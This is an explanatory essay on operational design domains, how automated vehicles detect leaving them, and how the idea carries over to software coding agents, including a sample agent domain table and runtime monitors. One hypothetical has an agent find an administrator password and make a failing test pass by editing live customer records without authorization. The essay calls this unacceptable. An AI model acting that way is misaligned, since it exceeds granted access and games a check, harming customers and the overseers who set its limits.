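# Recognizing exit from an operational design domain, in automated vehicles and in software agents

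## What an operational design domain is, and what it means to leave it

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have built a driving automation system, such as certain roads, weather, hours and speeds. ASAM, a standards association for the car industry, gives the examples of a low-speed shuttle, whose domain may include predefined urban routes shared with pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system, whose domain may include only dry, divided, four-lane roads. Nobody has claimed that the vehicle drives safely outside its domain, so it has to detect that it is leaving and respond sensibly while it can still drive.

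A software agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, reading the results and choosing its next action. Like an automated vehicle, it can be dependable in one setting and perform poorly in another, but the change of setting is usually harder to detect than a change in driving conditions such as a snowstorm.

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers know as J3016. SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers, prepared the current edition, dated April 2021, with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is also still in its first edition. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to DIN's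 *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project entry at the German standards institute, but no new edition appears to have come out yet.

### The terms

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does in real time in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. It excludes choosing where and when to go. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), and reserves the name ADS for levels 3 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, the machine does only part of the task and the human remains the driver.

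For the operational design domain SAE International has in mind the operating conditions under which a system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". One of its examples is a vehicle that operates only within a military base, by daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. However many conditions a domain contains, a feature has just one domain, and it works as designed only when all of the conditions hold together. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the relevant conditions and $A_i$ is the permitted range of the $i$-th, then

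$$\text{inside the domain} \iff x_1 \in A_1 \text{ and } x_2 \in A_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } x_n \in A_n .$$

A single reading outside the limits is therefore enough to show that the vehicle has left its domain, but showing that it is still inside requires checking every condition on the list. If nobody measures one of the conditions, the vehicle could be inside or outside even when the others are all met.

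ODD exit is the point at which actual conditions stop meeting the domain. SAE International uses the term without defining it separately, and its examples show why a precise definition is difficult. In these examples, a highway feature requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the system continues by relying on its digital map and the car ahead. When they later fade for longer, it asks the human to take over. On SAE International's account, the brief lapse need not count as an exit, because the automated driving system itself determines when a change in conditions calls for a response. This is sensible given how real roads vary, but it means that the boundary depends partly on the software as well as the written list of conditions, so an observer who had the list and knew the state of every lane line still could not identify the moment of exit.

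Fallback is the response to an ODD exit, or to a system failure that keeps the vehicle from driving reliably. A person takes over the driving, or either the person or the ADS brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. This may mean stopping in the lane, pulling out of traffic, or returning to the depot, and people dispute which stops count as minimal risk conditions.

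Driving and fallback are separate abilities. A level 3 system may handle a traffic jam but have no way to park itself when the road has no shoulder. SAE International allows an ADS to operate temporarily outside its domain while it carries out the fallback. A system whose abilities ended exactly at the domain's boundary could not get itself to safety after crossing it, so the written boundary has to lie some distance inside the limits of what the system can do.

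### Who has to notice

At level 2, the driver has to notice when the car leaves the operational design domain. The system steers and controls the speed, but it can recognize only some of the events on the road, so the driver must supervise it throughout and judge whether using it is appropriate. If it starts to rain while a feature meant for fair weather is on, the definition of level 2 does not require the feature to react.

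At level 3, the system becomes responsible for recognizing when it is about to leave its domain. SAE International describes level 3 and 4 features as designed to monitor and enforce the limits of their domain, and to prevent anyone from engaging them outside it. When a level 3 system determines that it is about to exceed those limits, it issues a request to intervene, then keeps driving for at least several seconds while the human gets ready. Until the request comes, the human may look away from the road. SAE International expects this person to be receptive rather than to monitor, and gives the example of a fire alarm, which people respond to without having watched it. They should also respond to an evident breakdown of the vehicle, such as a burst tyre, whether or not the system asks. If they ignore a request, some vehicles can make a controlled stop in the lane as a last resort, which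 SAE International counts as a function of the vehicle and not of the ADS.

A level 4 system may tell the occupant that the motorway is about to end and ask them to drive the rest of the way, but it cannot depend on a response. If the occupant is asleep, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A level 5 system has no operational design domain, but it must still pull over and wait in conditions that would stop any ordinary driver, such as a white-out or a flooded road.

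The automation levels describe how a feature is designed. SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level, and the manufacturer assigns it. Someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a level 3 car is still officially the "fallback-ready user". A level therefore specifies who is supposed to notice an exit from the operational design domain, without showing that anyone will.

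The public may not know whether the driver or the car is responsible for noticing an exit. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) calls J3016 today's prevalent taxonomy but collects many complaints about its clarity. It cites a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, at a time when no level 3 car had reached the European market. Newer level 2 systems, which let drivers take their hands off the wheel, may be even harder for users to tell from level 3. This confusion is dangerous because a driver who mistakes level 2 for level 3 leaves the exit unwatched while waiting for a warning that the car may never give.

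### Exit, failure and difficulty

Three kinds of event can leave an automated vehicle stopped or a human suddenly in charge of it, and they look much the same to a bystander.

A vehicle can leave its domain while every component is working. SAE International describes a level 3 feature that drives in dense traffic on a motorway. When the jam clears and the cars ahead speed up, the feature has to hand over to the driver. A human driver would find the road easier, but engineers did not build the feature for free-flowing traffic.

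A component can fail while all the outside conditions are fine. In another of SAE International's examples, a radar sensor stops detecting objects reliably, so the system prompts the human to intervene and slows down in the meantime. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, treats violated domain constraints and a failure of the driving automation as separate triggers for fallback.

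A vehicle can also meet a hard situation while it is inside its domain and working properly. For example, a level 4 vehicle may come upon unannounced roadworks and find no way round them. It reports this to a remote assistant, who sends it a new path, and it drives on. No fallback occurs, because the ADS never stops performing the driving task.

Each of these events requires a different detector. The system can detect an exit by comparing its surroundings with a list of permitted conditions, and the broken radar by running self-diagnosis. Neither method will detect the problem at the roadworks, because the conditions are permitted and the hardware works. In that case, the system has to detect that it has no acceptable plan.

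Whether an event is an ODD exit or a hard situation inside the domain, however, depends on how the manufacturer wrote the domain. One of SAE International's example domains excludes roads under construction. For that feature, the same cones that were a difficulty for the level 4 vehicle would mark an ODD exit. The examples in J3016 are not always clear about this distinction. In one, a level 3 traffic-jam feature asks for help at a crash scene. J3016 presents this as a case of fallback, although nothing has failed and the example does not mention whether crash scenes lie outside the domain. When the boundary is vague, the system may have to treat an exit as a hard situation and recognize it only after running into difficulty, when it could have checked a list of excluded conditions.

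### What lies outside an agent's range

By analogy, an agent's operating domain is the written set of conditions under which someone has shown the agent to be reliable and permits it to act. Some invented examples show what falls outside it.

The first example is a new task for an office agent that files expense claims and almost never makes a mistake. Its owner asks it to reconcile a year of accounts across two ledgers that disagree. The tools and many of the steps are the same, but the job is far longer, and an early error about which ledger to trust will spoil all the work that follows.

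A software agent might shop reliably on web pages made of ordinary text, buttons and forms, then visit a ticket site that shows its seating plan as a single picture and releases seats not paid for within two minutes. The agent can still click, and each click still produces some result, but it may well buy the wrong seat.

An agent that repairs bugs in medium-sized Python projects with good automated tests might end up working on the control software of an industrial pump, which has no tests and runs only on hardware the agent cannot reach. The agent can still write a plausible repair just as quickly, but it can no longer find out whether the repair works.

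The three kinds of driving event have equivalents for software agents. For the Python agent, working on the pump software is an exit from the domain, an expired password for the test server is a component failure, and an obscure timing bug in a familiar project is a hard situation inside the domain.

### Competence and permission

The definition of an agent's operating domain requires both reliability and permission, which set different boundaries. The competence boundary is the limit beyond which a system no longer succeeds often enough. The permission boundary is the limit of what somebody has authorized the system to do, regardless of what it is able to do.

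A driving domain usually combines limits on what the vehicle can do with limits set for legal or business reasons. SAE International notes that the limits generally reflect technological capability but may also reflect business considerations such as revenue potential and risk management. A robotaxi may stop at a certain street because its maps end there, or because the operator's licence does. The software that enforces the limit need not distinguish these reasons, since the vehicle does the same thing in both cases. SAE International separates them only at level 5. A system that can drive on every road in the United States, but is barred from Canada and Mexico for legal or business reasons, still counts as level 5 because the restriction doesn't reflect its ability.

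An agent can easily exceed its competence without exceeding its authorization, or the reverse. The agent in the pump software is working outside its competence, but its owner put it there and authorized it to edit the files. Now suppose the agent is back in a familiar Python project, with instructions to repair one failing test, and finds an administrator's password for the live customer database in a configuration file. It could easily make the test pass by correcting the records directly, but nobody has authorized it to touch them.

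These crossings call for different detectors and different responses. A good estimate of the agent's chance of success would flag the pump but miss the database, where success is nearly certain. A list of authorized actions would flag the database but miss the pump. The agent might reasonably continue with the pump if an engineer who has the hardware helps. The database action is unacceptable however skilled the agent is, unless someone with the authority to permit it does so. A better model moves the competence boundary outwards but not the permission boundary, so more and more of what the agent could do well is forbidden.

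### Specify, observe, decide, respond

Under safety guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within defined conditions, that it detects when these no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state through a human driver or a minimal risk condition. Detection has two steps that can fail independently, so it is better to divide the whole process into four: specifying the boundary, observing the conditions, deciding whether the system has crossed the boundary, and responding.

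Several of the example domains in J3016 require "fair weather conditions", which a rain sensor cannot check until someone defines the phrase as a quantity. Engineers have developed formal and machine-readable specifications for this reason. Even with a limit in millimetres per hour, the vehicle still needs an instrument that measures rainfall and a rule for handling noisy readings. A rule that reacts to a single high reading will produce false alarms, perhaps from the spray of a passing lorry. Waiting for a minute of high readings leaves the vehicle driving outside its domain for that minute, and misses a shorter cloudburst entirely. The vehicle must also respond safely once it detects an exit, for example by not stopping just beyond a blind bend.

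When developers cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the conditions they have defined, the York guidance has them consider further restrictions. They can also restrict the domain when a condition is hard to observe. A vehicle that cannot sense black ice can be limited to temperatures above 3 °C, which a thermometer can check, but it will then sit idle on many cold, dry mornings when it could have driven safely. Similarly, an agent that cannot judge whether it understands a codebase can be limited to code covered by automated tests, but it will then leave alone some untested code it could have changed safely.

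## Writing the boundary in terms a system can check

Engineers can turn "fair weather" into something a vehicle can check once they agree on what to measure, in which unit and over what period. The British Standards Institution (BSI) and ISO have both published lists of the quantities to consider.

### Attributes, limits and combinations

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the BSI specification known as PAS 1883, sorts the conditions into three categories. Scenery is whatever doesn't move, such as road type, lane width, junctions, road surface, tunnels and roadworks. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles such as fog and smoke, light, and the radio and satellite connections that some vehicles rely on. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

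ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), keeps these families and adds rules for writing the domain down. A statement may include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only when another condition holds, and its boundary must be objective. PAS 1883 contributed to the ISO standard and has since become a guide to applying it, according to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025).

Each attribute needs a limit. Khastgir gives rainfall in millimetres per hour and suggests calling it light below 2.5, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light, and night means less than 1 lux. Snow is harder because directly measuring how fast it falls is a poor way to judge its effect on a vehicle, so Khastgir uses how far a person can see through it instead.

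A limit with a number and a unit can still be ambiguous. If 2 mm of rain falls in three minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the rainfall is 2 mm/h averaged over the hour and 40 mm/h averaged over the shower. A vehicle with a limit of 10 mm/h would be inside its domain by the first average and outside it by the second. Khastgir therefore requires anyone who sets a rain limit to state the period and area over which it applies.

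One worked example in PAS 1883 comes from an off-road trial at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. The vehicles could drive in spaces shared with pedestrians, in wind up to 15 m/s and rain up to 10 mm/h. Khastgir gives the domain twice, as a checklist and as a set of sentences. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the sentences allow both without mentioning depth. A programmer working from the sentences would let the vehicle into deeper water than one working from the checklist.

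A weakness of checklists is that they treat each attribute separately, as did the previous section's rule for being inside a domain. Many real limits depend on each other. In one of Khastgir's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 mph in dry conditions but only 40 mph in rain. A list of separate ranges cannot express this, because if it permits both rain and 60 mph, it also permits 60 mph in rain.

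### A rule that returns true or false

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, supplies a logical form that can. He complains that SAE International's definition rests on the phrase "operating conditions" without saying what one is, and he builds the idea up from smaller parts. An attribute is a quantity with a value at each time and place, such as the type of road. A statement compares an attribute with a fixed value. A specification is either one statement or several that the writer joins with "not" and "and":

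$$\text{Spec} ::= S \;\mid\; \neg\,\text{Spec} \;\mid\; \text{Spec}_1 \wedge \text{Spec}_2 .$$

The vehicle's sensors supply the current operational domain, which is the list of values that the attributes have here and now. If $c$ is that list, then

$$c \in \text{ODD} \iff \text{Spec}(c) = \text{true}.$$

Monitoring the domain then means evaluating the specification again and again as $c$ changes.

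Take a short rule that permits driving on divided roads in rain of no more than 10 mm/h:

$$(\text{road} = \text{divided}) \wedge (\text{rain} \le 10).$$

On a divided road with 4 mm/h of rain, both statements are true, so the rule is true. If the rain increases to 12 mm/h, the second statement becomes false, so the rule is false and the vehicle has left its domain. If the rain gauge breaks, the rule has no truth value on a divided road, but it is still false on an undivided one. Shakeri's two truth values do not include "unknown", so an engineer has to decide separately what the vehicle does when a reading is missing.

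Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but "not" and "and" are already enough for the limit that depends on rain:

$$\neg(\text{speed} > 70) \wedge \neg(\text{rain} > 0 \wedge \text{speed} > 40).$$

A vehicle traveling at 55 mph meets this condition in dry weather but violates it as soon as rain starts. It can then return to its domain by slowing down, which would not help if the violated condition were the type of road.

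Writing a boundary as a formula requires choices that are easy to miss in the wording. Shakeri gives the example of a system for motorways without pedestrians "up to speed of 60 km/h", which he formalizes as speed less than 60. The formula therefore excludes driving at exactly 60 km/h, although the wording allows it. This hardly matters for a car's speed, but the same mistake in a limit with only a few whole-number values, such as a minimum number of lanes, would change which roads are allowed.

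He also does not specify how to allow for measurement error or how long a statement may stay false before it counts as an exit. The duration matters in cases like SAE International's fading lane lines, where applying the formula strictly would mean reporting an exit at the first faded metre.

Software can check that a specification is well formed before any vehicle uses it. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote the ISO attributes as templates in Pkl, Apple's language for configuration files. Their template accepts a lane width only between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. It has no default for the side of the road on which traffic drives, so anyone who fills it in has to choose. Such checks catch mistakes like a lane width typed in centimetres, but they cannot show that 2.7 metres was the right limit.

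### The conditions nobody listed

A specification also needs a rule for attributes it leaves out. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, an omitted attribute may take any value, so a domain that never mentions smoke permits driving through smoke. This is fine if the engineers tested the sensors in smoke and dangerous if they forgot about it, and the document looks the same in both cases. Skoglund and colleagues use a restrictive definition, which permits only what the writer has specified. This is safer for known attributes, because if the writer forgets to mention gravel roads, the vehicle stays off them. It does not help with an attribute that nobody has thought of, because the vehicle cannot check that something is absent when it has no name and no sensor for it.

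Learned components make such attributes more likely. Engineers can limit the depth of standing water because they know how water affects tyres and brakes. They don't have a comparable understanding of how a neural network finds pedestrians in camera images. Khlaaf (2023) notes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. The network might rely on the contrast between clothing and background, or on a camera height that happened to be constant in the training data. Neither appears in the three families of attributes, and the engineers may not discover that the network relies on either until it fails.

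The published lists already include some of these discoveries. In *Defining the operating environment*, part of the York guidance, Hawkins mentions cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. He says that none of the published lists is guaranteed to be complete, and advises developers to begin with a coarse description and add detail where experience shows that the vehicle is sensitive. This advice is practical, but it means that some vehicle has to encounter a condition before anyone writes it down.

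Even a complete list would soon become too large to test. Twenty attributes with four bands each give $4^{20}$ combinations, about a trillion. Hawkins warns that this growth can make a very detailed description intractable.

ISO accepts that in practice no definition will cover every attribute of the target operational domain, its term for the place where a vehicle will operate. It concludes that the vehicle needs an objective boundary and a fallback for when it crosses that boundary. However, a condition missing from the specification can't trigger the fallback. Neither PAS 1883 nor ISO 34503 covers the requirements for monitoring the attributes, which the next section discusses.

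### Deriving the boundary from data

If people cannot list the conditions, a computer might infer the boundary from records of where a system has operated. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded state as a point $x_i$ in a space whose axes are measured quantities such as speed and distance. Around each point they place a smooth bump that has height 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away:

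$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width of the bump. The method makes it wide where recorded points lie close together and narrow where a point is isolated, so that one stray record does not vouch for a large area around it. The bumps combine into a single score, the affinity:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

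A new condition that scores 0.6 from one recorded point and 0.5 from another has an affinity of $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The condition counts as inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. The method sets this threshold using held-out recordings, so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of them. When engineers know that certain points lie outside the domain, the method narrows the bumps that contribute most at those points until the affinity there falls below a cap.

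Christensen and colleagues tried this on the two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system that handle vertical and horizontal manoeuvres. They had 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal. They knew the true domain of each, so they could score the derived boundary on a million test conditions. With the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of the held-back recordings, more than 99% of the conditions the method accepted for the vertical part were inside its true domain, compared with 79% if it had accepted everything. However, it accepted only 59% of the conditions inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal domain.

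The method rarely missed an exit, but it raised false alarms on about half of the permitted conditions. This far exceeds the 10% budget because the budget applies to conditions like the recorded ones, while half the test conditions were spread evenly over the allowed ranges, including large regions with no recordings. How annoying the false alarms would be in service depends on how often aircraft enter those regions.

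A simpler way to draw a boundary from data is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every point. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data and tested which boundaries excluded it. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of held-out points from that region, because it fills in any gap surrounded by data. The bumps accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when the method was given examples from the region as points to exclude.

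These results show how well the method recovers a known boundary. The paper states that this boundary marks where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If pilots regularly flew in a dangerous condition and recorded it, that condition would fall inside the boundary. The test data came from the same sources as the recorded points, and the tests did not cover mislabelled records or a change between development and use. People also still have to choose the axes, and if nobody recorded icing, the boundary cannot exclude it.

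### Deriving the boundary from failures

Another approach is to search for conditions in which the system fails. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) uses a language model to choose the tests. A person first supplies categories and keywords for each. The language model picks one keyword per category, software turns the combination into an input such as an image, and the system under test passes or fails. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the results to estimate, for each category, where failures are likely and how uncertain that estimate is. On a set fraction of steps, the Gaussian process's suggestion replaces the language model's choice.

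Martin and colleagues first tested the search on known failures, which they planted themselves. They trained networks to recognize ten digits in ten colours, leaving out of the training data either every 7, every cyan digit, or ten random pairs of digit and colour. The search did much better on the missing digit and the missing colour than on the random pairs, as one would expect if it generalizes from the failures it has already found. After two failures on cyan digits, it can try other cyan digits, but when the missing pairs are random, a failure on a green 4 doesn't help it find one on a pink 9. The statistical model may add to the difficulty because it treats each category separately, while the random failures depend on the combination of digit and colour.

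They then tested AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft in camera images, without planting any failures. They combined five categories (time of day, cloud, background, season and weather) into 1,440 possible conditions and used software to render these as artificial images. Replacing some of the language model's choices with the statistical model's suggestions exposed failures faster than replacing them with random choices, and exposed many more failures than making no replacements. When the language model could choose when to consult the uncertainty estimates, it performed worse than with either kind of replacement, partly because it sometimes repeated tests.

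Engineers can use a search like this to learn that a detector struggles in, say, fog over mountains, and write that down as an exclusion. The search covers only the keywords it is given, and a person still has to define the categories, which Martin and colleagues hope to change in later work. A detector may struggle with an artificial picture of fog for reasons that do not apply to real fog. The search is also poor at finding isolated failures, which matter as much in a safety case as failures that form a pattern.

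### An operating domain for one coding agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to maintain its Python web services. The following domain is invented, and its numbers are starting points that the company would have to confirm or change through trials.

| Condition | Threshold | How software observes it | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Python 3.10 or later in every file the task may change | File types and the declared version | Success on past tickets from these services, with mixed-language tickets scored separately |
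| Repository size | At most 100,000 lines | A line count that leaves out generated files and copied libraries | Success by size band, with no drop in the largest band |
| Tests at the start | All pass on three runs in a row, and they execute 80% of the lines in the files to be changed | A test run and a coverage report before any edit | Changes that passed the tests and that engineers then inspected for faults the tests had missed |
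| Database changes | New optional columns only; no edits to stored data | A scan of the proposed change; credentials that cannot do more | Trials on a copy of the database, including undoing each change |
| Tools | Editor, test runner and version control, in fixed versions | A comparison of the available tools with the approved list | Trials with exactly this set |
| Expected task length | At most one hour for an engineer who knows the service | An estimate from the ticket, checked against similar past tickets | Success by length band, and a record of estimated against actual times |

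The thresholds, joined by "and", form a specification in Shakeri's sense. The specification can also set limits on combinations of conditions. If trials showed that long tasks go wrong mainly in large repositories, the company could allow one-hour tasks only in repositories below 50,000 lines and limit tasks in larger ones to half an hour.

The rows mix limits of competence with limits of permission. The limits on size and length reflect where the agent has been shown to work. Most of the limits on the database and the tools exist because the company does not want an agent altering customer records. Marking each row with its reason would help people see which limits are based on competence and should be revisited when a better model is available.

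The conditions also become observable at different times. Software can check the language, the size, the tests and the tools before the agent edits a line. For example, a ticket asks for a service to accept longer phone numbers. The repository has 40,000 lines of Python, the tests pass and the estimate is twenty minutes, so the task meets the specification and work begins. Ten minutes later, the agent finds that the database stores phone numbers in a column limited to 15 characters. Widening an existing column is not a permitted change, so the task is now outside the domain. The repository has not changed, but a condition about the task has become known. The company therefore has to run the check again on each proposed change. The final section on agents discusses where in the software this check belongs.

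Expected task length is the weakest row because the software can check only an estimate until the work is over. If half of the tickets estimated at an hour turn out to take three, a one-hour limit lets in many three-hour tasks, so the evidence for this row has to include the accuracy of the estimates.

Some conditions cannot be observed in advance by any method. Suppose the company widens the phone-number column, but another team's billing program reads that column every night and cuts off anything after 15 characters. The repository contains no reference to the billing program. The tests pass and the change looks correct, but the invoices go wrong a day later. The same kind of trouble can come from a setting that exists only on the live servers, a customer whose software depends on a quirk that the agent cleans up, or a ticket whose author meant something other than what they wrote.

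The company could require a register of every program that reads each database, and keep the agent away from services without one. That would exclude many services where the agent would have done well, and registers go out of date. The company could also have engineers follow each trial ticket for several weeks after the change goes live, so that the measured success rate includes failures from hidden dependencies even though no threshold refers to them. The rate then holds only as long as such dependencies stay about as common as they were in the trials. If the company moves the agent to an older group of services with more hidden dependencies, the agent may fail more often even though every row of the table is still satisfied.

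### Reliable at what success rate

Every threshold in the table depends on how often the agent has to succeed. METR, a research organisation that measures the capabilities of AI models, shows this for task length. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds with a given probability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's chart as of May 2026, gives an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. An operator who accepts a 50% success rate could therefore set the task-length limit at 16 hours, while one who needs 80% would have to set it at about 3 hours.

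METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough. The 50% figure is therefore a lower bound, and the gap between the two figures may be wider than fivefold.

Few companies would accept one failed change in five. METR obtains its horizons by fitting a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles. A curve through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3.1 hours would cross 95% at about half an hour and 99% at about four minutes. If the true 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the 95% and 99% horizons are even shorter. These two horizons are calculated from the curve, not measured, and a few faulty test tasks could shift them a good deal at such high success rates. They still suggest that a one-hour limit is ambitious for a company that wants 95% of changes to succeed.

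The horizon also can't be used directly in the table. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work that a program can score, and its human times come from skilled people who were new to the code. An engineer who knows a service may finish in an hour what would take a newcomer most of a day, so an hour in the table could correspond to several hours on METR's scale. A company might use the published horizon to choose which task lengths to try first, and then rely on its own tickets.

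### Whether a general-purpose agent has a design domain

One objection is that a system has a design domain only if someone designed it for one, and nobody designed a general-purpose agent for Python services of up to 100,000 lines. Its developers trained it on whatever text and code they could get, and they sell it for almost any task a person can do at a computer. On this view, the agent resembles a level 5 vehicle, which has no domain, and the table describes the company's caution rather than the agent.

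Khlaaf accepts the premise but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that the risks of general models are impossible to assess without a defined domain, because there are too many applications to examine. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and don't try to certify a generic vehicle for all purposes. She proposes defining a domain for each intended use of a model and assessing the risks within it. The same model would need separate assessments as a medical assistant and as a tool for writing advertisements, even where the hazards overlap, because those hazards can have different sources and consequences.

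Khlaaf describes such a domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the points at which the system can be attacked or can pass harm on, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. These headings help an analyst search for possible harms. They are less useful to software deciding whether to start on a ticket, because most have no threshold and the list omits repository size and task length. Khlaaf encourages organisations to add categories for their own field, so a table like the one above can serve as the machine-checked part of her scheme.

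A company that adopts this reply has to measure the domain instead of reading it off a design, and it can estimate how many trials that will take. If the agent completes $n$ trial tasks without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the true success rate is above $p$ once $p^n \le 0.05$. That takes 14 tasks for a rate of 80%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. Any failure raises the number of tasks needed. The tasks have to be a fair sample of the work to come, and the company needs a separate set for every band it wants to make a separate claim about, such as large repositories or database changes. Most software teams can gather 59 past tickets, but most can't gather several hundred for each band and have engineers check every result, so a small company will probably have to accept a narrow domain or a modest success rate.

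Even then, the objection partly holds. Engineers who design a motorway feature around visible lane lines know why it needs them, so they can reason about a road they have never tested. Measuring where an agent succeeds doesn't explain why it succeeds there. If it succeeds in repositories of up to 100,000 lines, its owner still can't reliably predict whether it will do just as well or much worse in repositories of 150,000 lines.

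The measurement also applies to only one version of the model. A new version may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well, so the company has to repeat the trials and add the model version to the table as a seventh row. Software can compare the model's reported name with the approved one at the start of each task. But if the supplier changes the model and keeps the name, the check will pass and the agent will run on a model the company hasn't tested.

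## How a vehicle checks its conditions while driving

The British and ISO standards for writing down a domain leave manufacturers to work out how a vehicle should check it on the road. The software that does this, called a monitor, runs alongside the driving system and reports whether conditions are still inside the vehicle's operational design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of monitor from software that rejects inputs unlike the training data, and from software that looks for anomalies in a model's internal states or outputs. The paper applies this scheme to aircraft that land by camera. A domain monitor checks the conditions rather than the driving, so it can raise an alarm while the vehicle is still driving well.

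### From readings to a signal

A hypothetical motorway feature is designed to operate only on mapped motorways in daylight, at up to 130 km/h, in rain of no more than 10 mm/h, and with no roadworks. Its monitor uses satellite positioning and a map, a clock, wheel-speed sensors, a rain sensor behind the windscreen, cameras, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), a weather service, and fault reports from the vehicle's own components.

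Most of these readings have to be converted into attribute values. The satellite receiver gives coordinates, which the software has to match to a road on the map before it can look up the road's class. The rain sensor responds to drops on the glass, so engineers have to calibrate it against rainfall and average its output over the period in the specification. An attribute may also combine several measurements. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, by Torens, Gupta and colleagues, gives an example in which "light rain" means that droplet size and rain rate are both below set values.

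Readings also go out of date. A vehicle at 130 km/h covers almost 22 km in ten minutes, so a ten-minute-old rain report for where it was then may be a poor guide to the road it is on now. If the report indicates dry conditions but the windscreen sensor detects rain, the engineers need a rule for which reading the vehicle should use.

Once the values are available, a computer can easily compare them with the specification. The simplest output is "inside" or "outside", but the rest of the vehicle can also use separate signals for "unknown", when a reading is missing or too old, and "close to the limit". Reporting which condition failed also helps, since slowing down corrects only some violations.

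### Which conditions are easy to observe

A geofence (a boundary drawn on a map) and the class of road are among the easiest conditions to check, because the map covers the road ahead as well as the vehicle's current position. If the motorway ends in five kilometres, the monitor can report this five kilometres in advance. The check can still fail when the map is out of date, or when a positioning error of a few metres makes the vehicle appear to be on a service road beside the motorway.

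Time and speed are also easy to measure. A vehicle can check a limit based on the time of day with a clock and a table of sunset times, but a domain that defines daylight in lux requires a light sensor, because a storm can make it dark at noon. The vehicle controls its own speed but not the speed of the traffic around it, so a feature for traffic jams can't use the speedometer to predict when the jam will clear.

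Rain and visibility are harder to check. Weather services describe areas much larger than a stretch of road, and the windscreen sensor measures only rain that has already reached the car. A camera can estimate visibility from how far away it can detect lane markings or other vehicles. But an empty road at night may have nothing distant to detect, and a dirty lens can look like fog.

Road surface and roadworks are the hardest conditions to check. Torens and colleagues point out that an engineer can easily write "cobblestone" into a domain, but a sensor may not reliably distinguish it from concrete. Roadworks can consist of cones, barrels, a worker with a flag or a freshly painted lane line, and if the crew arrived an hour ago, the map probably doesn't show them. The vehicle then depends on its cameras and lidar, and on learned software to interpret their data.

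That dependence is awkward because the domain exists partly to keep the learned software away from scenes it handles badly. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) suggest that a monitor for a camera-based network should perhaps not use that camera's images at all, and could use the weather and the time of day instead. This is good advice for detecting rain, but a monitor that ignored the cameras would have very little else to detect a row of cones with. A broadcast from the road crew would solve the problem wherever crews reliably sent one.

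### Checking written limits

The most direct design turns each line of the specification into a test. Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center and Clausthal University of Technology built tools that do this for aircraft. An engineer enters the lower and upper bounds of each attribute in a graphical editor, and can add warning bounds. The editor exports a structured text file, and a translator turns each bound in it into a trigger in RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams. A trigger reports a violation as soon as the incoming data meet its condition.

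They applied this to a drone whose camera looks for people on a landing pad. The person detector's domain was an altitude of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll within 10 degrees of level. The team took these limits from the conditions in which they had recorded the training images. People would look too small for the detector above 50 metres and too large below 20. A drone can measure its altitude quite well, even though nobody can directly measure whether the detector is about to overlook someone.

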